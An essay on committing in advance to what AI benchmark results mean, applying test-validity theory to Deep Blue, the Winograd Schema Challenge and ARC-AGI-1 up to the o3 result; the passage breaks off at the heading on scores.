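# Committing in advance to what an AI benchmark result would mean

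## What a test score is taken to show, and how test theory sets out the argument

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks test a narrow skill, such as transcribing speech, and their scores measure more or less what people want to know. Scores on reasoning benchmarks are harder to interpret. People care whether a program can complete a row of shapes mainly because they take success as a sign of a broader ability, such as abstract reasoning. Psychologists call this broader ability the construct, to distinguish it from the score. Inferring the construct from the score requires an argument, which people usually write down only after they know how the system did.

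Medicine and psychology partly remedy this habit with preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated copy of their hypotheses and analysis plan before the data exist. Benchmark makers could also publish an outcome table, which lists, before the test, what they will conclude from each possible result. For some seventy years, researchers in educational and psychological testing have worked on what such a document should contain, under the name of validity. Validity is how far evidence and argument support a particular reading or use of a test score.

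### Chess, 1979 to 1997

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote that programs might well come to beat anyone at chess, but that they would be "programs of general intelligence" rather than just chess programs, and could get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. He called this speculation and warned that his opinions might change as AI developed.

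In February 1996 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won the opening game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. That one game changed Hofstadter's view of chess. "I used to think chess required thought," he said in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times wire story. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He explained that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. In 1979 he had put chess alongside music and literature as a creative pursuit, but he now put it below them.

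Other people in the same story drew different conclusions from the same games. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be champion within a decade, admitted that he had not expected brute-force calculation to get a machine so far. But Deep Blue also discarded useless lines of play without searching them, as a human player does, and Simon was willing to call that thinking. The philosopher John Searle disagreed, saying that chess is a game of perfect information with a best move in every position, so a machine that plays it well is no more important than a pocket calculator. Frederick Friedel, Kasparov's adviser on computers, saw "elements of strategic understanding" in the machine's play.

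Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* after Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996. He observed that Deep Blue could not even answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. He thought the match had thoroughly disproved Hofstadter's 1979 prediction, but that in a deeper sense it proved Hofstadter right, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and finding where the machine was weak. Davis added that the essential point would remain even if a later program overcame that human advantage. He therefore counted Kasparov's victory in favour of the thesis, but would not have counted a defeat against it.

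Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in May 1997. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, Drew McDermott (1997) admitted that a year earlier he had told an introductory AI class that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. He also noted that many people were now "rushing to assure us" that the result had no bearing on the future of AI.

### Toulmin's scheme

None of these people disagreed about the moves or the result. To find where they did disagree, it helps to break an argument into its parts. The usual method comes from *The Uses of Argument* (1958), by the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Suppose a laboratory gives a language model 200 puzzles. Each puzzle describes in a few sentences how six people sit around a table and asks who sits opposite a given person. The model gets 180 right.

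| Part | What it is | In the seating test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The facts the argument starts from | The model answered 180 of 200 puzzles correctly |
| Claim | The conclusion someone draws from the score | The model can reason deductively |
| Warrant | The general assumption that licenses the step from score to claim | A system that solves nine in ten such puzzles works the answers out from the clues |
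| Backing | The grounds for believing the warrant | The laboratory wrote the puzzles afresh, and guessing would yield only about 40 correct answers |
| Qualifier | The strength and scope of the claim | Probably, and for arrangements of six people |
| Rebuttal | A condition under which the warrant fails | Unless the model had seen the puzzles before, or other software solved them |

Both rebuttals describe common problems with AI tests. Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data, so the model may recall an answer that it could not have derived. A harness is the software around a model that sets its tools, its memory and how it receives a task. If the harness passes each puzzle to a separate logic program, 180 correct answers may be due to that program and reveal little about the model.

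In the chess case, the warrant changed while the data stayed the same. Hofstadter's warrant in 1979 was that only a generally intelligent program could beat every human player, and he withdrew it in 1996. Simon could keep the claim because he used a different warrant, that selective search is a form of thinking. Searle's remark about perfect information is a rebuttal that anyone could have written down in 1979, since the rules of chess were the same then. Searle had not changed his position, as he had already written a book arguing against the possibility of mechanical thought.

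### From kinds of validity to a single argument

Testers in the early 1950s had two main ways of defending a test. They could show that its items covered an agreed body of content, as in a spelling test, or that its scores tracked an agreed criterion, such as later grades. Neither way works for a quality like anxiety or reasoning, for which nobody has a complete list of contents or a universally accepted criterion. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl held in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that in such cases the investigator has to study what construct accounts for performance on the test. This applies to reasoning tests for machines as well.

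Cronbach later insisted that one validates an interpretation of the data, never the test alone. In an influential 1989 chapter, Samuel Messick then combined the separate kinds of validity into a single overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on scores.

This was tidy in theory but of limited help to anyone validating a test. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the profession's official standards explained at length how to collect each kind of evidence but gave little guidance on which kind to collect. Of the 25 standards on validity in the 1985 edition, 16 concerned criteria. Kane compared the situation to an old joke about a pilot who tells the passengers that the plane has lost its compass and radio but is making excellent time thanks to a tail wind. A tester told only that more evidence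 is better will reasonably gather whatever is easiest to collect.

Kane's remedy is to state the chain of inferences and assumptions that leads from test performance to a conclusion or decision, and then to evaluate that chain, looking hardest at the assumptions most open to doubt. He called the chain the interpretive argument in 1990 and again in a 1992 article, *An Argument-Based Approach to Validity*. By 2013, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, he was calling it the interpretation/use argument. The validity argument is the evaluation of the chain, which covers whether it is complete and whether its assumptions have support.

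The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint work of three American professional bodies, also ties validity to the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. According to the Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* (2022), neither the Standards nor most well-known theorists explain how to weigh separate pieces of evidence to reach an overall judgment. The essay also warns that a full network of claims, warrants and backing can overwhelm people so much that they do no validation at all.

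### Kane's four inferences

The later form of Kane's chain usually has four links: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on assessment in simulations and elsewhere, describes the assumption behind each link and the kind of evidence that would support it.

**Scoring** turns a performance into a number. The tester assumes that the number captures what mattered in the performance, and the evidence for this comes from careful work on the wording of items, the scoring options and the training of raters. The assumption fails if the answer key is wrong, if the grading program rejects correct answers in an unexpected format, or if the harness cuts the model off before it has finished. Such faults can raise or lower a score, so people defending a high score have as much reason to look for them as people defending a low one.

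**Generalization** is the inference from a score on these items, on this occasion, to performance on all the similar items the tester might have used. Kane points out that we say "John got a 60 on the placement test" and leave out the date, the auditorium and the professor who marked it, because we assume that none of them made a difference. With a language model, the corresponding assumption is that the score doesn't depend on which puzzles of that kind were used, which run was scored, how the instruction was worded or, perhaps, which harness was used. The most obvious way for the inference to fail is contamination, where the model does well on the 200 published puzzles but badly on 200 new ones.

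A small sample is another common defeater. If each puzzle is an independent draw, a score of 90% on 200 items has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about two percentage points, so a rival's 92% doesn't show that the rival is better. Ranking systems is even harder when a test is saturated, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. A saturated test can still support the claim that these systems solve such puzzles, but not a ranking of them.

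**Extrapolation** goes further, from tasks like those on the test to different kinds of behaviour elsewhere. Kane's running example is an algebra test that a college uses to place new students in either calculus or a remedial course. The test may consist of separate multiple-choice questions answered in one session, but the college takes the score to show an ability to use algebra in a variety of settings. That interpretation requires some understanding of how the two kinds of performance are related, for instance that they use the same mental processes. It fails if the student has a way of answering that works only on the test.

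For a reasoning test, this link generally involves a further inference, which Kane's report lists separately, from the score to an unobservable construct that explains it. Together, the two inferences are probably the weakest part of most arguments about machines. Kane notes that the general version of an interpretive argument applies to some population of examinees, and that the tester may have to adjust it for anyone outside that population. Hofstadter's expectation about chess was an extrapolation from people. It is safe enough to assume that a human grandmaster can also discuss poetry, but Deep Blue was outside the population for which that assumption held.

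**Decision** is the step from a conclusion about the examinee to an action. It relies on assumptions about outcomes and values. A college that sends low scorers to a remedial course assumes that the cutoff is sensible, that the course teaches the missing algebra, that students above the cutoff would gain little from it, and that reducing failures in calculus is worth the money. People often leave such assumptions unstated, and any of them can be false even if the test measures algebra well. A company that releases or withholds a model because of a test result relies on the same type of assumptions.

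Each link depends on the links below it but not on those above. If the algebra test turns out to demand a lot of reading, the score is a poor measure of algebra, and everything the college based on it is in doubt, including placement. If the test predicts calculus grades badly because the calculus instructor teaches the necessary algebra in class, the placement scheme fails, but this gives no reason to doubt that the score measures algebra skill. An objection to a benchmark result therefore undermines only the link it breaks and the links above it. For example, evidence that a model's skill does not carry over to everyday work is not evidence that the model failed to solve the puzzles.

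### When the argument may change

Kane divides the evaluation of an argument into two stages, which he first called formative and summative and later development and appraisal. During development, the test's makers work on the test and its interpretation together and may change either to fit the other. Most of this work is analysis, such as listing which algebraic techniques the calculus course uses. The makers are openly sympathetic to the argument, because they are trying to build a plausible case. During appraisal, someone takes a reasonably mature version of the argument and challenges its weakest assumptions with data. Kane likens the two stages to Karl Popper's conjecture and refutation. He thinks a study showing that calculus requires algebra would waste effort, because nobody doubts it, and that the cutoff score should be studied instead.

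If an assumption fails under appraisal, the test's makers may abandon the whole project, or change the test or its interpretation so much that they are back in the development stage. If the failed assumption was not central, they may instead drop it and accept a narrower interpretation. For example, a college that had also used its algebra test to place students in science courses, and found that it did not work there, could give up that use and keep the rest. Kane even says that changing the argument "to fit the data" can sometimes strengthen the case.

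Allowing the argument to be revised seems to permit the habit that advance commitment is supposed to curb, and Kane concedes that a changing interpretation gives the validator "a moving target". Revision is harmless only if the revised argument is treated as a new conjecture and tested on new data, because the result that prompted a revision cannot also test it. A revision made after an appraisal therefore requires another appraisal, unlike one made during development.

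However, Kane did not intend "a sharp temporal division" between the stages. That is reasonable for a school test that runs every year because, as the Center for Assessment observes, the people in charge of a working programme can rarely scrap it and have to look for improvements as the evidence comes in. An AI benchmark, by contrast, is often remembered for a single headline result. Unless its makers date their argument, outsiders cannot tell whether a given qualification was part of the original interpretation or was added once the score was known.

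The interpretation/use argument is the one that can be finished and dated before the test. The validity argument can only be partly ready by then, because some of its evidence does not exist yet. Newton (2013), in *Two Kinds of Argument?*, concludes that there is really just one argument, the validity argument. That may be right as a matter of logic, but this difference in timing is reason enough to keep two names.

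An argument written and dated in advance will not list every rebuttal. Kane grants that the possible challenges to an interpretation may be infinite, and that each attempt to check an assumption brings in further assumptions. Scientists avoid this regress by taking some things as given. A psychologist who measures reaction times, for example, does not first re-establish the physics of the electronic timer. So a late objection can be legitimate even if it was not on the list. But its absence shows that the makers either did not think of it or thought it too unlikely to mention, and readers can take that into account.

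### Borsboom's objection

Some theorists think validity is a fact about the test and the world, and does not depend on an argument for interpreting the scores. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. A thermometer measured temperature before anyone wrote an argument about it, and a well-argued interpretation of a broken thermometer is still wrong. Applied to chess, the view implies that whether differences in general intelligence produce differences in machines' chess results does not depend on anything Hofstadter wrote in 1979 or said in 1996.

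This definition has much in its favor, because it provides a definite causal question where arguments about benchmarks are often vague. But it defines validity for measuring a particular attribute, so someone has to name the attribute before the question can be answered, and a single test could be taken to measure many. Kane gives the example of a set of passages with questions, which could be read as a measure of skill at answering questions about passages, of reading comprehension, of verbal aptitude or of intelligence. The first reading is much safer than the last. The causal relation may also hold in one population and fail in another, as chess suggests. And even if validity is a plain fact, people have to assemble evidence into an argument to find out whether a test is valid.

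For present purposes, the two positions are less opposed than they look. Borsboom and colleagues define what has to be true for a score to measure an ability, and Kane describes how to make and test the case that it is true. It therefore makes sense to include the causal condition in the warrant whenever the claim is about an ability. For the seating puzzles, the warrant would be that differences in deductive reasoning, not in memory or the harness, produce the differences in score.

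Cizek similarly complains in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for what people do with it. Whether or not one splits the term, writing the claim about ability separately from the rule for action is wise, because different evidence would defeat each.

### Reinterpreting a result and learning from it

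Post hoc reinterpretation is changing one's account of what a result shows after learning the result. The term refers only to timing, so it covers both sensible and evasive changes. Learning from a result is narrower, and happens when the result, or an inspection of how the system achieved it, gives people a reason to believe an assumption in the argument more or less strongly.

Hofstadter's change of mind is an example of both. He had held that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. By 1996 a program was close to beating anyone, and because engineers had built it move generator by move generator, everyone could see that it was only a chess program. To keep the old warrant, he would have had to credit Deep Blue with general intelligence. Dropping it was the better choice, and he did so openly. His published prediction did not prevent the reversal, but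 it let readers see that he had reversed himself. Readers could not make the same comparison for people who announced in 1997 that chess had never had much to do with intelligence and had left no earlier statement.

To check an objection raised after a result, we can ask whether the same person would have raised it had the score gone the other way. Searle's point about perfect information passes, since it applied equally when machines were losing. Davis's reading does less well, because Kasparov's win supported it but his defeat could not count against it.

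It also matters whether someone who gives up one test commits to what the next would show. Hofstadter moved on to music and literature, which he thought required a soul. If a computer produced either at an artistic level, he said, "I would feel this is a terrible thing," which left open what he would conclude.

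## The Winograd Schema Challenge: a test whose authors listed the objections first

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a reading test for machines, in 2011. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a fuller account he wrote with Ernest Davis and Morgenstern in 2012, set out in advance what a pass would mean and what would spoil that inference. Few of the people who argued about Deep Blue had done either before the match. Davis had also reviewed Hofstadter's book.

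### How one word flips the answer

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words and contain a pronoun that refers to something different in each. In the best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," the word "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Readers can tell which is meant because they know that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too big or the container is too small.

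The other words are the same in both sentences, so they give no help. A program that always picks the first noun, or the nearest one, will be right about one sentence and wrong about its twin. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so such a program scores about 50%, the same as guessing.

The name comes from Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis on language understanding contained a harder pair of sentences. In one, city councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because they "feared" violence, and in the other because they "advocated" it. Grammar doesn't settle who "they" are, so readers work it out from what they know about councils, protests and reasons for refusing a permit.

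### What a pass would show

The strongest version of the claim was that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly was very probably "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". Levesque and colleagues thought it wiser to make a weaker claim, as Alan Turing had done with his own test. They claimed only that the program would be showing behaviour we would call thinking in a person, and left the question of whether it really thought to philosophers. To pass, it had to come near human accuracy, presumably close to 100%. They also said that wrong answers would mean the program had serious gaps in its understanding.

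Levesque and colleagues justified the test by arguing that only background knowledge could produce the right answers. They found it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the words "feared" and "advocated" could flip the answer about the councilmen. They wrote that using what we know is "the only explanation that makes sense of our ability ...". But that remark is about people, and applying it to a program requires the same extrapolation from people to machines that had failed for chess.

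### The rebuttals they wrote in advance

Levesque and colleagues then looked for ways to answer correctly without understanding, and made rules to exclude them. They rejected a schema in which women stop taking pills because they are "pregnant" or "carcinogenic". Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program can use these constraints, which linguists call selectional restrictions, and ignore the rest of the sentence. They also rejected a schema in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because it is going so fast. Both vehicles can go fast, but "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in print, so the researchers replaced the racecar with a delivery truck.

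"The Winograd Schema Challenge" required each schema to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text would reliably give the answer. The paper noted that this assumed nobody had posted the answers on the web. The sentences in a real test were to come from a hidden collection, and the paper's strongest claim explicitly excluded a program that had picked up hints from its text.

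In Toulmin's scheme, these objections are all rebuttals, because a pass shows thinking unless word associations or contamination revealed the answers. Levesque and colleagues stated the contamination rebuttal years before anyone trained a large language model on much of the web.

"The Winograd Schema Challenge" (2012) left one result open to interpretation, a pass by a program that learned only from text. The paper said "so be it" if statistical methods applied to large bodies of text turned out to work better than hand-coded knowledge. But it also said that a system using statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything that simulated reasoning, would not conform to the spirit of the test. People later argued about whether a program that learned only from text has world knowledge.

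Other researchers doubted that the rules would be enough. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) quotes a February 2011 email to Davis in which Douglas Hofstadter predicted "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that would solve the challenge "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". That year Ed Hovy, a language researcher, said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. After a talk in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the authors whether a pass alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. Charles Ortiz and others suggested in 2013 that systems should have to explain their answers, but the organisers saw no clear way to grade explanations and left them out.

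### From 58% to 90%

The only contest took place in 2016. Good schemas had proved hard to write, even for Davis, who managed about three an hour. The organisers therefore opened with 60 looser pronoun problems, which did not come in pairs, and kept the hidden schemas for a second round. Six systems entered, and the best scored 58%. Under the rules, that score meant no prizes and no second round, according to New York University's *The Winograd Schema Challenge* page, so the contest never used the schemas.

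Researchers then turned to the public collection and usually reported results on its first 273 sentences. Scores rose quickly once they began using language models, which learn to predict words from large amounts of text. The figures below come from Kocijan and colleagues.

| Date | System | Items | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best contest entry | 60 pronoun problems | 58% |
| 2018 | Rule-based system that searches for relevant knowledge | 273 public sentences | 57.1% |
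| 2018 | Early language models built for the task | 273 public sentences | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, without extra training | 273 public sentences | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronoun problems | 273 public sentences | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | RoBERTa | WNLI test items, from unreleased schemas | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on WinoGrande | 273 public sentences | 90.1% |
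| 2020 | GPT-3, without extra training | 273 public sentences | 88.3% |

Much as Hovy had predicted, the 72.5% came from a graduate student, Kocijan, and his co-authors. Crowd workers got 92.1% on 143 of the public schemas, so the best system was close to human performance by the end of 2019. The crowd workers' score was itself below the near-100% that the test's authors had expected from people.

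The WNLI result also shows that a low score can come partly from a test's format rather than a lack of ability. WNLI recasts schemas as questions about whether one sentence follows from another. In 2018, systems built on BERT did no better on it than a program that always gives the most common answer. The next year, Kocijan and his co-authors turned the items back into questions about pronouns, and accuracy rose to 74.7%.

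The 90.1% comes from *WinoGrande*, a 2019 paper by Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues that introduced a new test. They suspected that models were exploiting unintended patterns in the original items, so they built a collection about 160 times larger and tried to filter such patterns out. Crowd workers wrote 77,000 questions, and other workers discarded about a third as wrong, ambiguous or too easy to answer by association. A program called AfLite then filtered the rest for patterns that people could not see. RoBERTa converted each question into a list of numbers, and 64 simple classifiers, each trained on a random 10,000 questions, predicted the answers from those numbers alone. AfLite removed questions that the classifiers got right at least three-quarters of the time, 500 at a time, until few such questions remained.

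People scored 94% on WinoGrande, while the best models scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how much of its training set they used. But a model trained on that set then scored 90.1% on Levesque's original sentences. Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that this score might reflect flaws in the old items and overstate machines' common sense. In 2021, less than two years after they released WinoGrande, a system called UNICORN scored 91.3% on it.

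### Whether anyone had checked the safeguards

A written rebuttal is little use unless someone checks whether it applies to the test items. Levesque and colleagues compared Google hit counts, which they called "notoriously unreliable", and did so only for the schemas that worried them. It was not until 2018 that Trichelair and colleagues had people check the 273 sentences for word associations, which they found in 37 (13.6%). In one, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house and the owner has to get it "repaired" or "removed", and "repaired" suggests the roof because people repair roofs much more often than trees.

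In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) searched for cues that human checkers might miss. They tested a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande with sentences that had too much removed for a person to answer. In one version they deleted both candidates, leaving only "doesn't fit into" and "because it is too large". In another they kept only the part containing the pronoun. The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase, and if the remaining words held no cues, it should have done no better than guessing. They also gave a point only if the model got both twins right, which lowers the chance score to 25%.

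| What the model saw | Original: single sentences | Original: pairs | WinoGrande: single sentences | WinoGrande: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| Candidates deleted | 60.7% | 40.4% | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% | 53.1% | 22.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The original items did contain giveaways, and WinoGrande contained fewer, but these giveaways explain only part of the score. Given whole sentences, the model got 79% of the original pairs right, about twice as many as when the sentences were damaged. When Elazar and colleagues left out the sentences that Trichelair's checkers had flagged, accuracy on single sentences fell only from 89.7% to 89.5%. The rebuttal about word associations was therefore true of some items but did not overturn the result.

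The drop from 90% to 79% under pair scoring looks worse than it is. The original set had 136 complete pairs, and the two percentages work out to 28 wrong answers and 28 failed pairs, so each failed pair contained exactly one error. In those pairs, the model gave the same answer to both sentences even though the changed word should have flipped it. In the other four-fifths of the pairs, its answer changed when it should have.

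Elazar and colleagues also objected to the extra training. In one WinoGrande training question, a steel property is harder than a wooden one, and in one of Levesque's schemas, the model must work out what was made of steel when a ball crashed through a table. A model could learn the fact from the first and use it on the second. To test models without this training, they replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, hid the special word, and had the model choose between the two possibilities, such as "large" and "small". On WinoGrande all six models scored below 25% on pairs, and Elazar and colleagues concluded that the models were performing at random. That conclusion is too strong for the original schemas, where the two best models got 57.6% and 47.8% of pairs, and still got 54.8% and 42.5% without the flagged items. Elazar and colleagues gave more weight to WinoGrande because it had fewer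 giveaways, although they conceded that its sentences were less natural, which could explain the low scores.

The test's creators contributed to contamination by putting their collection on the web for developers to use. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58.2% of the original items appear in RedPajama, a large public body of training text, and about 30% in another called The Pile. RoBERTa got both trophy sentences right even with "trophy" and "suitcase" deleted, and Elazar and colleagues suspected that it had memorised this famous example. But RoBERTa's 89.0% on WNLI was for unreleased items, so memorised answers can't fully explain that score. GPT-3 had no extra training on pronoun problems, so coaching can't explain its 88.3%, but its training text did include some of the schemas. A sceptic could still combine the objections, since at least one applies to every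 result in the table.

The remaining safeguards got less attention. Kocijan and colleagues admit that it is often unclear where selectional restrictions end and common sense begins, and that the "Google-proof" requirement never specified which body of text to search. Ideally, readers would not notice that the pronoun was ambiguous, but Kocijan and colleagues knew of no one who had tested this.

### What the authors withdrew

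Davis and Morgenstern wrote the account of the defeat with Vid Kocijan, Thomas Lukasiewicz and Gary Marcus, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in 2023. Levesque was not a co-author, so the account represents the views of two of the three people who made the original claim.

They accepted the scores and agreed that machines had largely overcome the challenge as first formulated, but not that the machines therefore had common sense. They gave up the assumption behind that inference, writing that it had been a mistake to think a system needs commonsense knowledge, and the ability to reason with it, to work out what a pronoun refers to. A machine need not do it that way, even if people do. They also found fault with the items, which covered a narrow range of everyday knowledge and did not always meet the stated conditions, but they thought that even a corrected set would have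 shown competence only in the areas it covered.

In *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Browning and LeCun (2023) also fault the assumption that passing the test would show common sense. They argue that disambiguating sentences had only seemed to test it.

Anyone who accepts the schema scores but rejects the claim that the systems had common sense needs separate evidence that they lacked it. Kocijan and colleagues mention speech transcription that turns sense into gibberish and robots with little grasp of their surroundings, but these examples are irrelevant because those systems were not the ones that had solved the schemas. Their more convincing evidence is that large language models gave nonsensical answers and that, in tests, models that chose the right noun often could not identify the correct reason for the choice. This evidence would be relevant whatever the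 schema scores had been.

WinoGrande gave some further evidence about whether the old items or the warrant was at fault. Its makers had mainly blamed the items. If they were right, machines without common sense should have failed a cleaner set. Machines did well on WinoGrande by 2021, yet Kocijan and colleagues saw little progress in commonsense reasoning. This supports their view that the warrant was wrong, but only moderately, because WinoGrande was not very clean either. By their count, more than half of the filtered questions no longer had their twins, and some were easy to answer by association.

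The 2012 list omitted the decisive objection, though Levesque and colleagues came close to it in the same paper when they rejected captchas, the distorted numbers that websites ask visitors to read, as a test of thinking. They imagined a program that had learned from an enormous database of distorted digits and did as well as people, and said the task might be "too limited to draw a general conclusion". They did not apply that objection to their own test, but Hofstadter had already done so in his email, when no system could do much better than guess. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that he and the other early critics were right.

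They now doubt that any test of many small instances of a single simple task can measure common sense adequately, so they have at least said in advance how they would respond to a high score on the next such test. They suggest instead free-form questions about long documents, or new tasks that a system has to carry out from spoken or written instructions, but they do not say what score on these would persuade them.

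### Schema items today

GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023 and, according to LLM Stats' *Winogrande* page, still had the highest score of 21 listed models in May 2026. This is probably because developers lost interest in the test, since newer models far exceed GPT-4 on other tests. Schema items are also nearly saturated because systems are so close to human accuracy.

Small changes to the items can still lower scores, at least in older models. Gevers and colleagues rewrote WinoGrande's validation questions so that the blank came at the end, and dropped 82 that broke the schema rules. Every model they tested did worse on the rewritten set. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 78% to 70%. The rewriting also changed the scoring, from the probability of the words after the chosen noun to the probability of the noun itself, so the new wording may not account for the whole drop.

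Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, applies ideas from measurement theory to tests of this kind. He finds that recent language models do well on the standard test sets but often fail after slight changes that he would expect a person to handle. Levesque and colleagues had built one such change into every schema by pairing each sentence with a twin, but their rules called for testing a machine on only one of the two.

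## ARC-AGI-1 and the o3 result of December 2024

Kocijan and colleagues wanted future tests to set a system new tasks instead of many small instances of the same task. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, had already built something close to that. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (2019) consists of 1,000 puzzles, each meant to follow its own rule. It was later renamed ARC-AGI, after artificial general intelligence, and is now called ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from its successors. Language models did badly on it for five years, until a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024. By then Chollet had said a lot in public about what such a score would mean.

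### The puzzles and the definition behind them

An ARC puzzle shows about three pairs of grids. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern or by extending a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second, including choosing its height and width. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, one per colour. Chollet published 800 puzzles, half of them for training, and held back 200.

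He designed the test around a definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is not intelligence, because developers can buy skill with unlimited training data. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and experiences into skill at new tasks. Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

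and a system's intelligence is the average over a stated range of tasks, weighted by how much each task matters. Priors are the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it gets while learning. If two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed less information is more intelligent.

Generalization difficulty is the share of the final solution that a system can't get from its training. Chollet defines it as H(final solution | training solution, initial system) / H(final solution), where H is the length of the shortest program that produces the item in parentheses and the bar means "given". If the simplest rule that worked in training also works in the test, the difficulty is zero. In his example, a program learns that the point −0.75 on a line is false and 0.15 is true. "Greater than zero" is a short rule that fits both points, but it mislabels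 −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would label −0.1 correctly.

Nobody can compute H exactly, and an ARC score is just the share of puzzles solved. Chollet tried to control the terms of the formula through the test's design. The puzzles are new, come with few demonstrations, and require only "core knowledge", such as objects, counting and basic geometry, which children have by about the age of four. This works reasonably well for people. But a language model may have read any amount of relevant material beforehand, so its score measures its skill, but we don't know the priors and experience to divide that skill by.

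### What was on record before the result

In the 2019 paper, Chollet also predicted that if a program reached human level on ARC, people could show it a handful of demonstrations and have it do a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. He thought it would also be easy to work with, because it would share people's basic knowledge and behave as they expected. He based this partly on the fact that people's results on intelligence tests predict their success at other mental tasks, so he was again extrapolating from people to machines.

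Chollet called his claims "highly speculative" and compared them to Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to broad cognitive abilities. He named the main rebuttal, that ARC might be open to "unintelligent shortcuts", and listed the fact that nobody had established the test's validity as one of its weaknesses. So most of an interpretation/use argument was in print five years before the result, but it lacked a definite score at which the claim would apply.

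On 11 June 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize, a contest with a little over $1 million in prize money and a grand prize for the first team to reach 85%. Entries had to run within 12 hours on one modest chip without internet access. Knoop described 85% as the lower bound of the human average. A day later, ARC Prize (2024) corrected this in a launch update, because researchers had tested people only on the easier training puzzles. It called the target "somewhat arbitrary". The target was meant to be high enough that reaching it would count as solving the test, but low enough to allow for flaws in the test.

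On launch day, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released an interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, in which he asked whether a score of 80% by the biggest model within a year would mean that language models were on track for AGI. Chollet doubted that it would happen, and said that if it did, one would have to look at how the model had done it, because a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memory. Asked what would change his mind, Chollet said he needed to see a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was truly new relative to its training data.

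That was a real commitment, but it was hard to hold him to it because he didn't say how many cases would be enough, and only the developer knows what the training data contain. He was more definite about which methods were legitimate and what a solution would mean. He accepted letting a model write and run code, but considered it cheating to generate millions of puzzles in the hope of covering the hidden ones. He thought a clean solution would probably be a huge milestone, though not necessarily AGI in itself.

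In the launch update, ARC Prize likewise wrote that beating the test was "necessary, but not sufficient" for AGI. But it added that a solution would "at a minimum" solve the biggest problem with AI products, the low trust that comes from hallucination and inconsistency.

In the summer of 2024, before o3, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that solving ARC would not necessarily lead to AGI and that heavy search violated the spirit of the test. She was referring to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had just scored about 50% on a sample of public puzzles by having GPT-4o write roughly 5,000 programs for each one and revise the best. Mitchell compared this to computer chess and said she would be disappointed if brute force solved ARC.

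In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 18% of the semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize had not published these puzzles but did send them to outside companies' models. It concluded that o1 was still fitting a curve to its training data, and predicted that similar systems would struggle with problems that required entirely new reasoning. It also noted that blind search could solve at least half of ARC.

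### The scores

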